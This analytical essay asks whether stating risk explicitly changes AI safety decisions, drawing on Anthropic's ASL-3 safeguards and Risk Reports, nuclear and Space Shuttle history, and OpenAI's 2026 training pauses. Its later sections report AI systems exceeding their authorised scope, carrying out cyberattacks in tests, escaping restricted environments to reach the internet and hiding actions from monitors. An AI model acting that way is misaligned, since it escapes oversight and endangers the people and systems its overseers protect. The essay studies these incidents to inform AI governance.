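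Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, was far enough below the threshold for the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. But it had noticed some improvement on tests related to biological weapons, so it decided to use those safeguards on its next frontier model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before they were needed and to start learning how to improve them.

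That model was Claude Opus 4. It did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some tests, and some outside testers reported that its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not determined whether the model required ASL-3, but "could not rule out the need". Anthropic's announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, says the policy required stricter safeguards both for models that had reached a threshold and for models that the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it.

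The precaution was selective. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, had improved less, and Anthropic released it under ASL-2.

ASL-3 included classifiers that ran during conversations, slower monitoring afterwards, and payments to people who reported jailbreaks. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One control limits how fast data can leave its secure systems, so that a thief would be more likely to get caught while copying a file as large as the weights.

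This episode is good evidence for simple triggers. Anthropic added substantial safeguards without first settling how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die. The burden of the false alarm, if it was one, was also fairly small, as the example in the table requires. Testing before the release suggested that the classifiers would need only moderate extra computing power, and in February 2026 Anthropic described the burden of ASL-3 on its operations as reasonable. It said the policy had led it to develop better classifiers, and that some other companies had since introduced similar ones for biological weapons. However, Anthropic was assessing its own policy, and there is no comparison with a developer that published its risk estimates.

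However, Anthropic could not have designed the safeguards without a risk model. It consulted biosecurity specialists, including people from Deloitte and SecureBio, and reported that making these weapons takes a lot of knowledge and skill, often goes wrong, and usually includes at least one especially difficult step. An attacker would therefore need a model's help many times over a long period. This is why the safeguards focus on universal jailbreaks rather than blocking single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

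The threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but at first the classifiers covered only biological ones. Anthropic had evidently decided which of the four to deal with first, and nobody could have learned that from the threshold.

Anthropic did not publish details of the attacks it was most worried about, because it did not want to encourage anyone to try them. But it listed some of the uncertainties it would keep reviewing, including how long an attacker would need access to a model, how many potential attackers there were, and whether attacks were becoming more or less complicated. This is close to what Lempert's method requires. Readers can see which assumptions could undermine the policy, without Anthropic putting a number on any of them or helping an attacker.

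### The "zone of ambiguity"

When it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reserved the right to remove the stricter safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold. By February 2026 it had found that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to the thresholds, but the company was still very unsure whether those models had passed them.

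This was the "zone of ambiguity" around biological weapons, where Anthropic could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high.

A developer can be in this zone for a long time. In the earlier example of tests accurate to within a factor of three, a model's measured effect had to grow ninefold from when the developer could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold to when it could prove that it had. If the effect doubles every six months, that growth takes about 19 months. If the tests are accurate only to within a factor of ten, it takes more than three years.

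Anthropic could manage the ambiguity internally because its policy required safeguards in cases of doubt. But it had also hoped that when a model reached a threshold, it could add its own safeguards and use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act too. It reports that this had some effect but mostly did not work, because its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case". A company can decide to be careful because it cannot rule out a danger, but a government considering restrictions on a whole industry will usually want evidence that the danger is real.

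Sunstein's condition was not met here. People who disagreed about AI risk might have been willing to act together once a model reached the threshold, but nobody could establish that one had. They could proceed only by discussing the reasons for the threshold, few of which it included.

Stated assumptions could have made the uncertain test results more useful. Suppose tests show that a model raises an attacker's chance of success by somewhere between 0.03 and 0.3 percentage points, and that the threshold is 0.1. On its own, this result is inconclusive. Combined with the three risk models in the table, it gives the following expected deaths a year without safeguards:

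| Risk model | Expected deaths if the model adds 0.03 points | Expected deaths if it adds 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5 | 15 |
| Middle | 15 | 150 |
| High | 1,500 | 15,000 |

If a government tolerates 50 deaths a year, better tests would affect its decision only under the middle model. It needs to act if it believes the high model and does not if it believes the low one, whatever further tests show. It might therefore learn more by asking its intelligence agencies about the number of attackers than by waiting for another laboratory trial.

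A clearer risk model might still not have led to action, because it would not have changed the other two obstacles Anthropic describes. Anthropic also blames a political climate that favours competitiveness and economic growth, and says the safeguards required at its higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. But a clearer model would have given outsiders a way to question a developer that stayed in the zone, where a company may have commercial reasons not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold.

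### What can reasonably stay unstated

A developer has good reasons not to publish exact numbers. A precise figure for attempts would suggest knowledge that nobody has, and critics could attack the figure instead of the policy. If a developer published an estimate of five attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per success, and a critic found evidence for only two attempts, the estimate would look badly wrong. But the safeguards in the example would still be worthwhile, because they would save 36 lives a year and lose 20.

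Anthropic also has good reasons to keep some details of attacks secret. A would-be attacker might benefit from knowing which step the company's experts consider hardest, or which weapon they fear most. But knowing that Anthropic expects between one and ten attempts a year would not help anyone make a weapon.

These reasons justify declining to choose one exact number, but not leaving all the assumptions unstated. A developer could publish ranges, such as one to ten attempts a year and 5,000 to 500,000 deaths per successful attack, along with the kind of attacker it has in mind, what its safeguards cost and what evidence would lead it to move the threshold. Ranges this wide would be no more precise than expert estimates, but readers could still check the threshold against them. Gigerenzer argues for rules whose design people can inspect, Lempert's method requires a written set of assumptions,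 and Sunstein's agreements leave each party free to explain its own reasons.

The case for stating the risk judgement gets stronger as the required safeguards become more burdensome. A developer that adds a cheap classifier can reasonably act first and explain later, because it loses little if it is wrong. The same is not true of a developer that halts development or asks every competitor to halt. In the example, safeguards that result in 500 deaths a year would be a mistake under the low and middle risk models and clearly worthwhile under the high one. No trigger is a good choice under all three, so anyone who recommends such safeguards has to argue that the high model is likely enough to justify them.

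## Does stating risk explicitly change safety decisions?

A stated risk estimate changes a safety decision only if it leads the developer to do something its capability threshold alone would not. Suppose a developer's threshold is a 0.1 percentage point increase in an attacker's chance of success, and its new model adds 0.05 points. The model is below the threshold, so no extra safeguards are required. But if the developer expects 50 attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per success, the model would cause 250 expected deaths a year, and a developer that tolerates at most 100 should add the safeguards anyway. A developer could also relax safeguards that its threshold requires because its risk estimate is low.

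A risk estimate counts as changing a decision only if it was made before the decision, because people can always produce a number afterwards to justify what they have already chosen. A published risk report may inform readers, but if every release date and safeguard stays the same, it has not changed what the developer did.

### Reactor studies and Three Mile Island

In 1975 a team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, published the first full estimate of accident risk at American nuclear power plants. The team put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Regulators had written their rules mainly to guard against the sudden break of a large cooling pipe, but the team found that smaller leaks, equipment faults and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk.

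The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did little with this finding. In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the team had greatly understated its uncertainty, but also wanted regulators to use the method more. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. About ten weeks later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

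Rasmussen's team had studied plants of other designs and had not predicted this accident, but it had drawn attention to accidents of this kind. The NRC had an explicit risk estimate and a ranking of dangers, but neither had changed the agency's priorities.

After the accident, the NRC required better instruments, training and emergency procedures. This is weak evidence for the value of risk estimates, because engineers could justify most of those changes from the accident itself. A 1988 rule on power loss is better evidence. Risk studies had shown that losing all mains and backup power was an important danger at many plants, although no American core had ever melted that way. The rule required each plant to show that it could cope with such a blackout for a set number of hours, based partly on the reliability of its backup generators. Some plants added generators. The danger the studies identified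 proved real in 2011, when three reactors at Fukushima in Japan melted after losing power.

The NRC also asked the owner of every plant to search for weaknesses specific to that plant, and the owners identified more than 500 possible improvements. Explicit estimates have also led to looser rules. Under guidance from 1998, the NRC will generally consider a change to a plant's licence if the change adds less than one in a million per year to the chance of core damage. For example, an owner might ask to test a pump less often.

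Risk estimates affected nuclear safety decisions much more after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 than before. The methods had improved by then, but the accident had also made it hard for regulators to ignore the studies' findings, and the NRC could turn a finding into a legal requirement. It is difficult to say how much the estimates would have affected decisions without the accident.

### What NASA did with its estimates

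NASA had moved away from numerical risk estimates long before the Space Shuttle flew. In *The Space Shuttle: A Case of Subjective Engineering* (1989), Trudy Bell and Karl Esch describe an early calculation that gave the Apollo programme less than a 5% chance of landing someone on the Moon and bringing them back. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers could do irreparable harm. The agency came to rely on lists of parts whose failure would be catastrophic.

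The joints in the Shuttle's solid rocket boosters were on one of these lists. In 1982 NASA moved them to the most serious category because it no longer trusted a backup rubber seal to hold if the main one failed. The design now broke NASA's rule on backups, so managers waived the rule. When damage to the seals worsened in 1985, managers declared a "launch constraint", which should have stopped flights until someone resolved the problem. They then waived it before every flight, up to and including Challenger's last.

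Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one. It lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

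In his memoir, Feynman recalls asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that a main engine would fail. The engineers wrote about 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, and gave 1 in 100,000 only when Feynman pressed him. He had apparently been making decisions as if the risk were tiny, without having to defend a number to the engineers who disagreed.

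Neither estimate stopped the launch. The night before, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying because the forecast was far colder than the 53°F of the coldest previous launch, but their managers overruled them. The engineers had evidence of damaged seals but no estimate of the chance of failure at the forecast temperature.

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used only data from before the accident to estimate the missing number. They put the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F at 13% or more, compared with about 2% at 60°F. They knew in hindsight which question to ask, but an estimate of this kind would have been much more useful that night than either of the figures Feynman collected. Managers could have used it to compare launching in the cold with waiting for a warmer day, which a single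 failure rate for the whole programme would not have let them do.

### Experiments with numbers and words

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested how expressing probabilities as numbers affects national security professionals. Participants considered hypothetical decisions in which some received the chances of success in words and others in numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. But when participants had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, particularly among those whose estimates were already poor.

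An AI developer's leaders are like the people in the experiment who received estimates, and its risk analysts are like those who made them. The experiment therefore suggests that using numbers could make leaders more cautious but make weak analysts overconfident.

In medicine, numbers can make people less cautious. Peter Knapp, David Raynor and Dianne Berry (2004) told patients about the side effects of a cholesterol drug. Patients who read that constipation was "common" put their chance of getting it at 34% on average, while those who read the true figure of 2.5% put it at 8%. The patients who saw words also had a more negative view of the drug. For a rare catastrophe, words could just as easily lead people to underestimate the risk. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, an executive who takes a "very low" yearly risk to mean 1% is accepting 10,000 expected deaths a year, while another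 who takes it to mean one in a million is accepting one expected death a year.

There is better evidence from real decisions about heart disease. Kunal Karmali and colleagues (2017) reviewed randomised trials in which some doctors or patients received a calculated risk of a heart attack or stroke. In the trials that recorded prescriptions, 15.7% of patients whose risk had been calculated started or increased cholesterol drugs, compared with 10.7% of the others. In the trials that recorded heart attacks, strokes and similar events, 5.4% of patients whose risk had been calculated had one, compared with 5.3% of the others. Providing the risk apparently led doctors to prescribe more but had no measurable effect on how many patients had these events, although Karmali and colleagues considered the evidence low quality.

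Gareth Hollands and colleagues (2016) found even less effect when they pooled studies of people who had learned their genetic risk of a disease. Knowing the risk did little or nothing to make people stop smoking, eat better or exercise more. One plausible reason for the difference is that a doctor can respond to a risk score with a prescription, often under guidelines that link the two, while a smoker has to break a difficult habit. A developer that would have to delay a valuable product is in some ways more like the smoker.

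None of these studies involved a company deciding about a rare disaster, with estimates that vary by factors of hundreds.

### What goes into a Risk Report

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the most detailed attempt by an AI developer to state its risks. They developed partly because Anthropic had trouble applying a capability threshold. It did not want to rely solely on its subjective judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate entry-level research, so in February 2026 it also published an assessment of the risk of sabotage. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had served as a trial run, and put the risk from the summer 2025 models at "very low, but not fully negligible".

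A Risk Report goes further than the system cards that accompany new models, because it assesses both overall and marginal risk. Suppose that all companies' models together create a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe, and that without Anthropic's models the figure would be 1.9%. If Anthropic stated only its marginal risk of 0.1 percentage points, it would leave out the more alarming 2% figure. GovAI sees the reports as a way for Anthropic, even if it decides to continue development, to signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high.

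Anthropic's first report, from February 2026, assessed eight ways a misaligned model might cause serious harm, such as secretly doing poor work on safety research, poisoning its successors' training data, copying itself out of the company or distorting decisions inside governments. The August edition, *Risk Report* (2026), bases its case about misalignment on eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere, without the company knowing, is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

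Anthropic says Risk Reports "quantify risk", but these claims are in words. If "very unlikely" means a 5% chance that such misalignment exists, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that something would prevent the harm, then the chance that the misalignment exists and nothing would prevent the harm is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. If the phrases mean 0.5% and 80%, it is 0.005 × 0.2, or 0.1%. Two readers could accept both claims and still disagree about the risk by a factor of 20. The claims at least let a critic say which step in the argument is wrong, which a capability threshold alone does not.

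### Who checks the reports

Staff with ordinary clearance can read the unredacted version of a report, as can the executives who decide whether to proceed. The board and Long-Term Benefit Trust can also read it when marginal risk is central.

Under version 3.0 of the policy, an outside review was required only if a model was "highly capable" and Anthropic had "significantly redacted" the report. According to GovAI, "highly capable" is a very high bar. It means a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. The reviewer must then assess whether the redactions materially change the report's conclusions. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewer.

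METR has reviewed parts of the reports without waiting for these conditions, with varying levels of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the section on automated research, METR had much more non-public data. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any of the findings depended on the redacted material.

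METR's work on the February report showed a problem with treating the risk rating as separate from the threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic's models had already scored about as high as possible on most of its autonomy tests. Anthropic therefore relied primarily on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers. It inferred from this that the risk was very low. The rating thus depended on the capability judgement and could hardly have led to a different decision.

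In the August report, METR accepted the low risk rating but doubted that the models were still below the early warning threshold. If they had crossed it, the threshold would have required a developer to act even though the risk rating would have allowed it to carry on. An explicit risk judgement could change the decision in a case like this, and here it would have favoured less caution.

### From "very low" to "low"

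Anthropic raised its stated risk from misalignment from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" on 14 August. In another assessment, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", which shows that the risk can rise without changing the label.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic attributed the change to recent security incidents in which three of its models carried out cyberattacks during tests. The same pattern held for individual releases. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk as very low for Claude Opus 5 in July and low for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and it released both.

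The higher rating had no automatic consequence, because the policy requires no additional safeguards when risk rises from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also kept using its most capable model internally. According to the August report, this system, called Model 2, was better than anything the company had released, and staff "heavily used" it to write software and produce training data. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, but the rating does not seem to be the reason.

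Anthropic changed its practices after the incidents. It acknowledged that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise deliberately misconfigured so that a model can solve it only by going outside its permitted targets. It also renewed its efforts to repair or remove training environments that reward misaligned behaviour. It reports some improvement, which it thinks came from changes to training.

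All of this would make sense as a response to the incidents even if Anthropic had never published a rating. The incidents seem to have caused both the new tests and the higher rating, so the rating itself probably changed little.

A defender of the reports could fairly reply that a low risk should not stop a release, and that the real test will come when Anthropic rates a risk as moderate or high. But the company has not published a rating at which it would stop. If it announced, for example, that it would not release a model rated "moderate" without the board's approval, outsiders could watch for a delay after such a rating and for any reluctance to give one.

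The reports may also have effects that are harder to trace. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of them but changed his mind because Anthropic voluntarily disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information. Outsiders can use such disclosures to press for changes, even when the company makes none on its own.

### Does a costly threshold discourage honesty?

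Anthropic's earlier policy implied that the company would pause if its safeguards could not keep risks "below acceptable levels", but an escape clause allowed it to relax them if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 removed the implied promise to pause. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

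Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that the old promise made honest assessment harder. The higher thresholds required protection against theft by governments, which he did not think Anthropic could achieve in time without stopping or drastically slowing its work. Declaring that a model had crossed one of them would have been extremely damaging to the company, and he doubted that a pause by one company would do the world much good. Because the tests were ambiguous, staff had a strong reason to conclude that the model was still below the threshold. Karnofsky does not think that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure. He expects that describing a risk candidly will be easier when doing so does not commit the company to halting.

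GovAI broadly accepts this. If Anthropic had retained the promise and then used the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that it was adding very little risk even when that was untrue. GovAI would rather have a company admit that it will not pause alone than leave in place a commitment it would not honour.

Later events offer some support for this. In November, nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic declared the automated research threshold met based on what it expected from future models. A company still trying to avoid the declaration could easily have waited. But the models had improved greatly in those nine months and the wording of the threshold had changed too, so it is impossible to tell how much it mattered that declaring had become less burdensome. Some pressure to avoid declaring may also remain, since METR saw signs of a crossing in the July models earlier than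 Anthropic did.

The declaration also illustrates the critics' reply that candour achieves little if nothing follows from it. At this threshold, version 3.0 committed Anthropic to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects that the company describes as "no hard commitments". A pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and GovAI thinks it might have pushed others to act. GovAI expects much less reaction to a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues more bluntly that nothing in the new policy is a commitment, because Anthropic can change it at any time, so everything depends on trusting the company.

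The two sides are disagreeing about a product:

> chance of a response = chance that the company admits the danger × chance that anyone acts on the admission

Suppose a model is dangerous, and consider some invented numbers. Under a policy with a binding pause, the company admits the danger only 30% of the time but always acts when it does, so there is a response in 30% of cases. Without the pause, it admits the danger 90% of the time. If one in ten of those admissions leads to action by the company, its competitors or a government, there is a response in only 9% of cases, and the binding policy is better. If half of them do, there is a response in 45% of cases, and Karnofsky is right. With these numbers, removing the pause is an improvement only if more than a third of admissions lead to action.

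Karnofsky's argument is also a reason not to let the company be the only judge. The people who assess the model feel the pressure he describes because they work for the business that would suffer from a bad result. Outside evaluators would feel less of it, so if they made the assessment, a developer could keep serious consequences for a bad result without discouraging honesty as much. METR is the main organisation to have tried this with Anthropic, but so far its findings do not bind the company.

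Anthropic's best counterexample is that it delayed the general release of its powerful Mythos-class models when no threshold required it to. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, in thezvi, includes a reply from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to Nathan Calvin, an advocate who scrutinises AI companies, listing sacrifices the company had made for safety. According to Amodei, Anthropic had the models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. In the meantime it offered them to a limited group of partners for defensive work. He thinks this probably sacrificed much of a lead of several months.

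Anthropic has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, so this decision clearly differed from what its thresholds would have produced. A company can therefore act on a judgement about risk without a binding rule. But the case isn't evidence that stating the risk mattered, because Amodei describes a concern about what attackers could do with the models without estimating how likely or damaging the attacks would be. He was also defending his own company's record.

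### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI held back its own work three times between August and October 2026. It does not appear to have published an estimate of likelihood or severity to explain any of these decisions.

| Decision | Grounds that OpenAI or the press gave |
|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some training of its latest models, announced in August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July |
| 11-day pause in training its most capable models, ending on 1 October | A research model got limited access to the internet |
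| Shelving the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests |

The August pause is the hardest to interpret because OpenAI was dealing with both the attack on Hugging Face and the possibility that GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. The Critical threshold might have led to some kind of pause even without the attack.

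The September pause had a clearer cause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to get online. OpenAI paused in response to this incident, although the framework's capability thresholds did not require it to. It did not need to calculate a risk to see that its containment had failed.

A risk estimate would have been more useful in deciding when to restart training. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network and improved its monitoring. It reported finding no route to the internet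 that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors.

That conclusion does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, and OpenAI did not say how likely they were. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found other weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

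Anyone deciding how long to pause training is implicitly weighing the cost of the pause against the expected damage it prevents. If each day without training costs $50 million, an 11-day pause costs $550 million. If a serious escape would do $10 billion of damage, the pause pays for itself only if it cuts the chance of one by at least 5.5 percentage points. If the damage would be $100 billion, a cut of 0.55 points is enough. OpenAI may have made such a comparison privately, since its compliance document mentions unpublished risk estimates. Or it may simply have restarted training once its engineers had fixed every problem they found.

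The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra depended more on the model's behaviour than on its abilities. Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during internal tests. A capability threshold alone could not have produced this decision, because OpenAI had already released a model with Critical cyber capabilities. A successor with the same abilities and reliable behaviour might have been acceptable.

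Even so, "reliably" requires a judgement about risk. A model that exceeds its limits in one task out of 10,000 will do so 1,000 times a day if it carries out ten million tasks a day. That could be tolerable if the model usually just opens the wrong file, but not if it attacks another company's network. OpenAI must have decided that the failures were too frequent or too serious, but it has not published the rate it saw or the rate it would accept. Heavy public scrutiny at the time may also have made the company more cautious than its own estimates would have.

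David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches and resigned in October, thought that documents were not the main problem. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi recounts Robinson's belief that AI companies are not being nearly careful enough, and that the remedy has to include their culture as well as rules and laws. This is one person's account, but his work at OpenAI was to describe its risks in public, and he did not think that was enough.

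OpenAI's new stage-by-stage reviews may produce better evidence, because a safety case should set out the company's reasoning before a training run or release begins. The effect of stating the risk would be much easier to see if a review led OpenAI to cancel a run that had crossed no threshold and caused no incident, and the company published the estimate that persuaded it.
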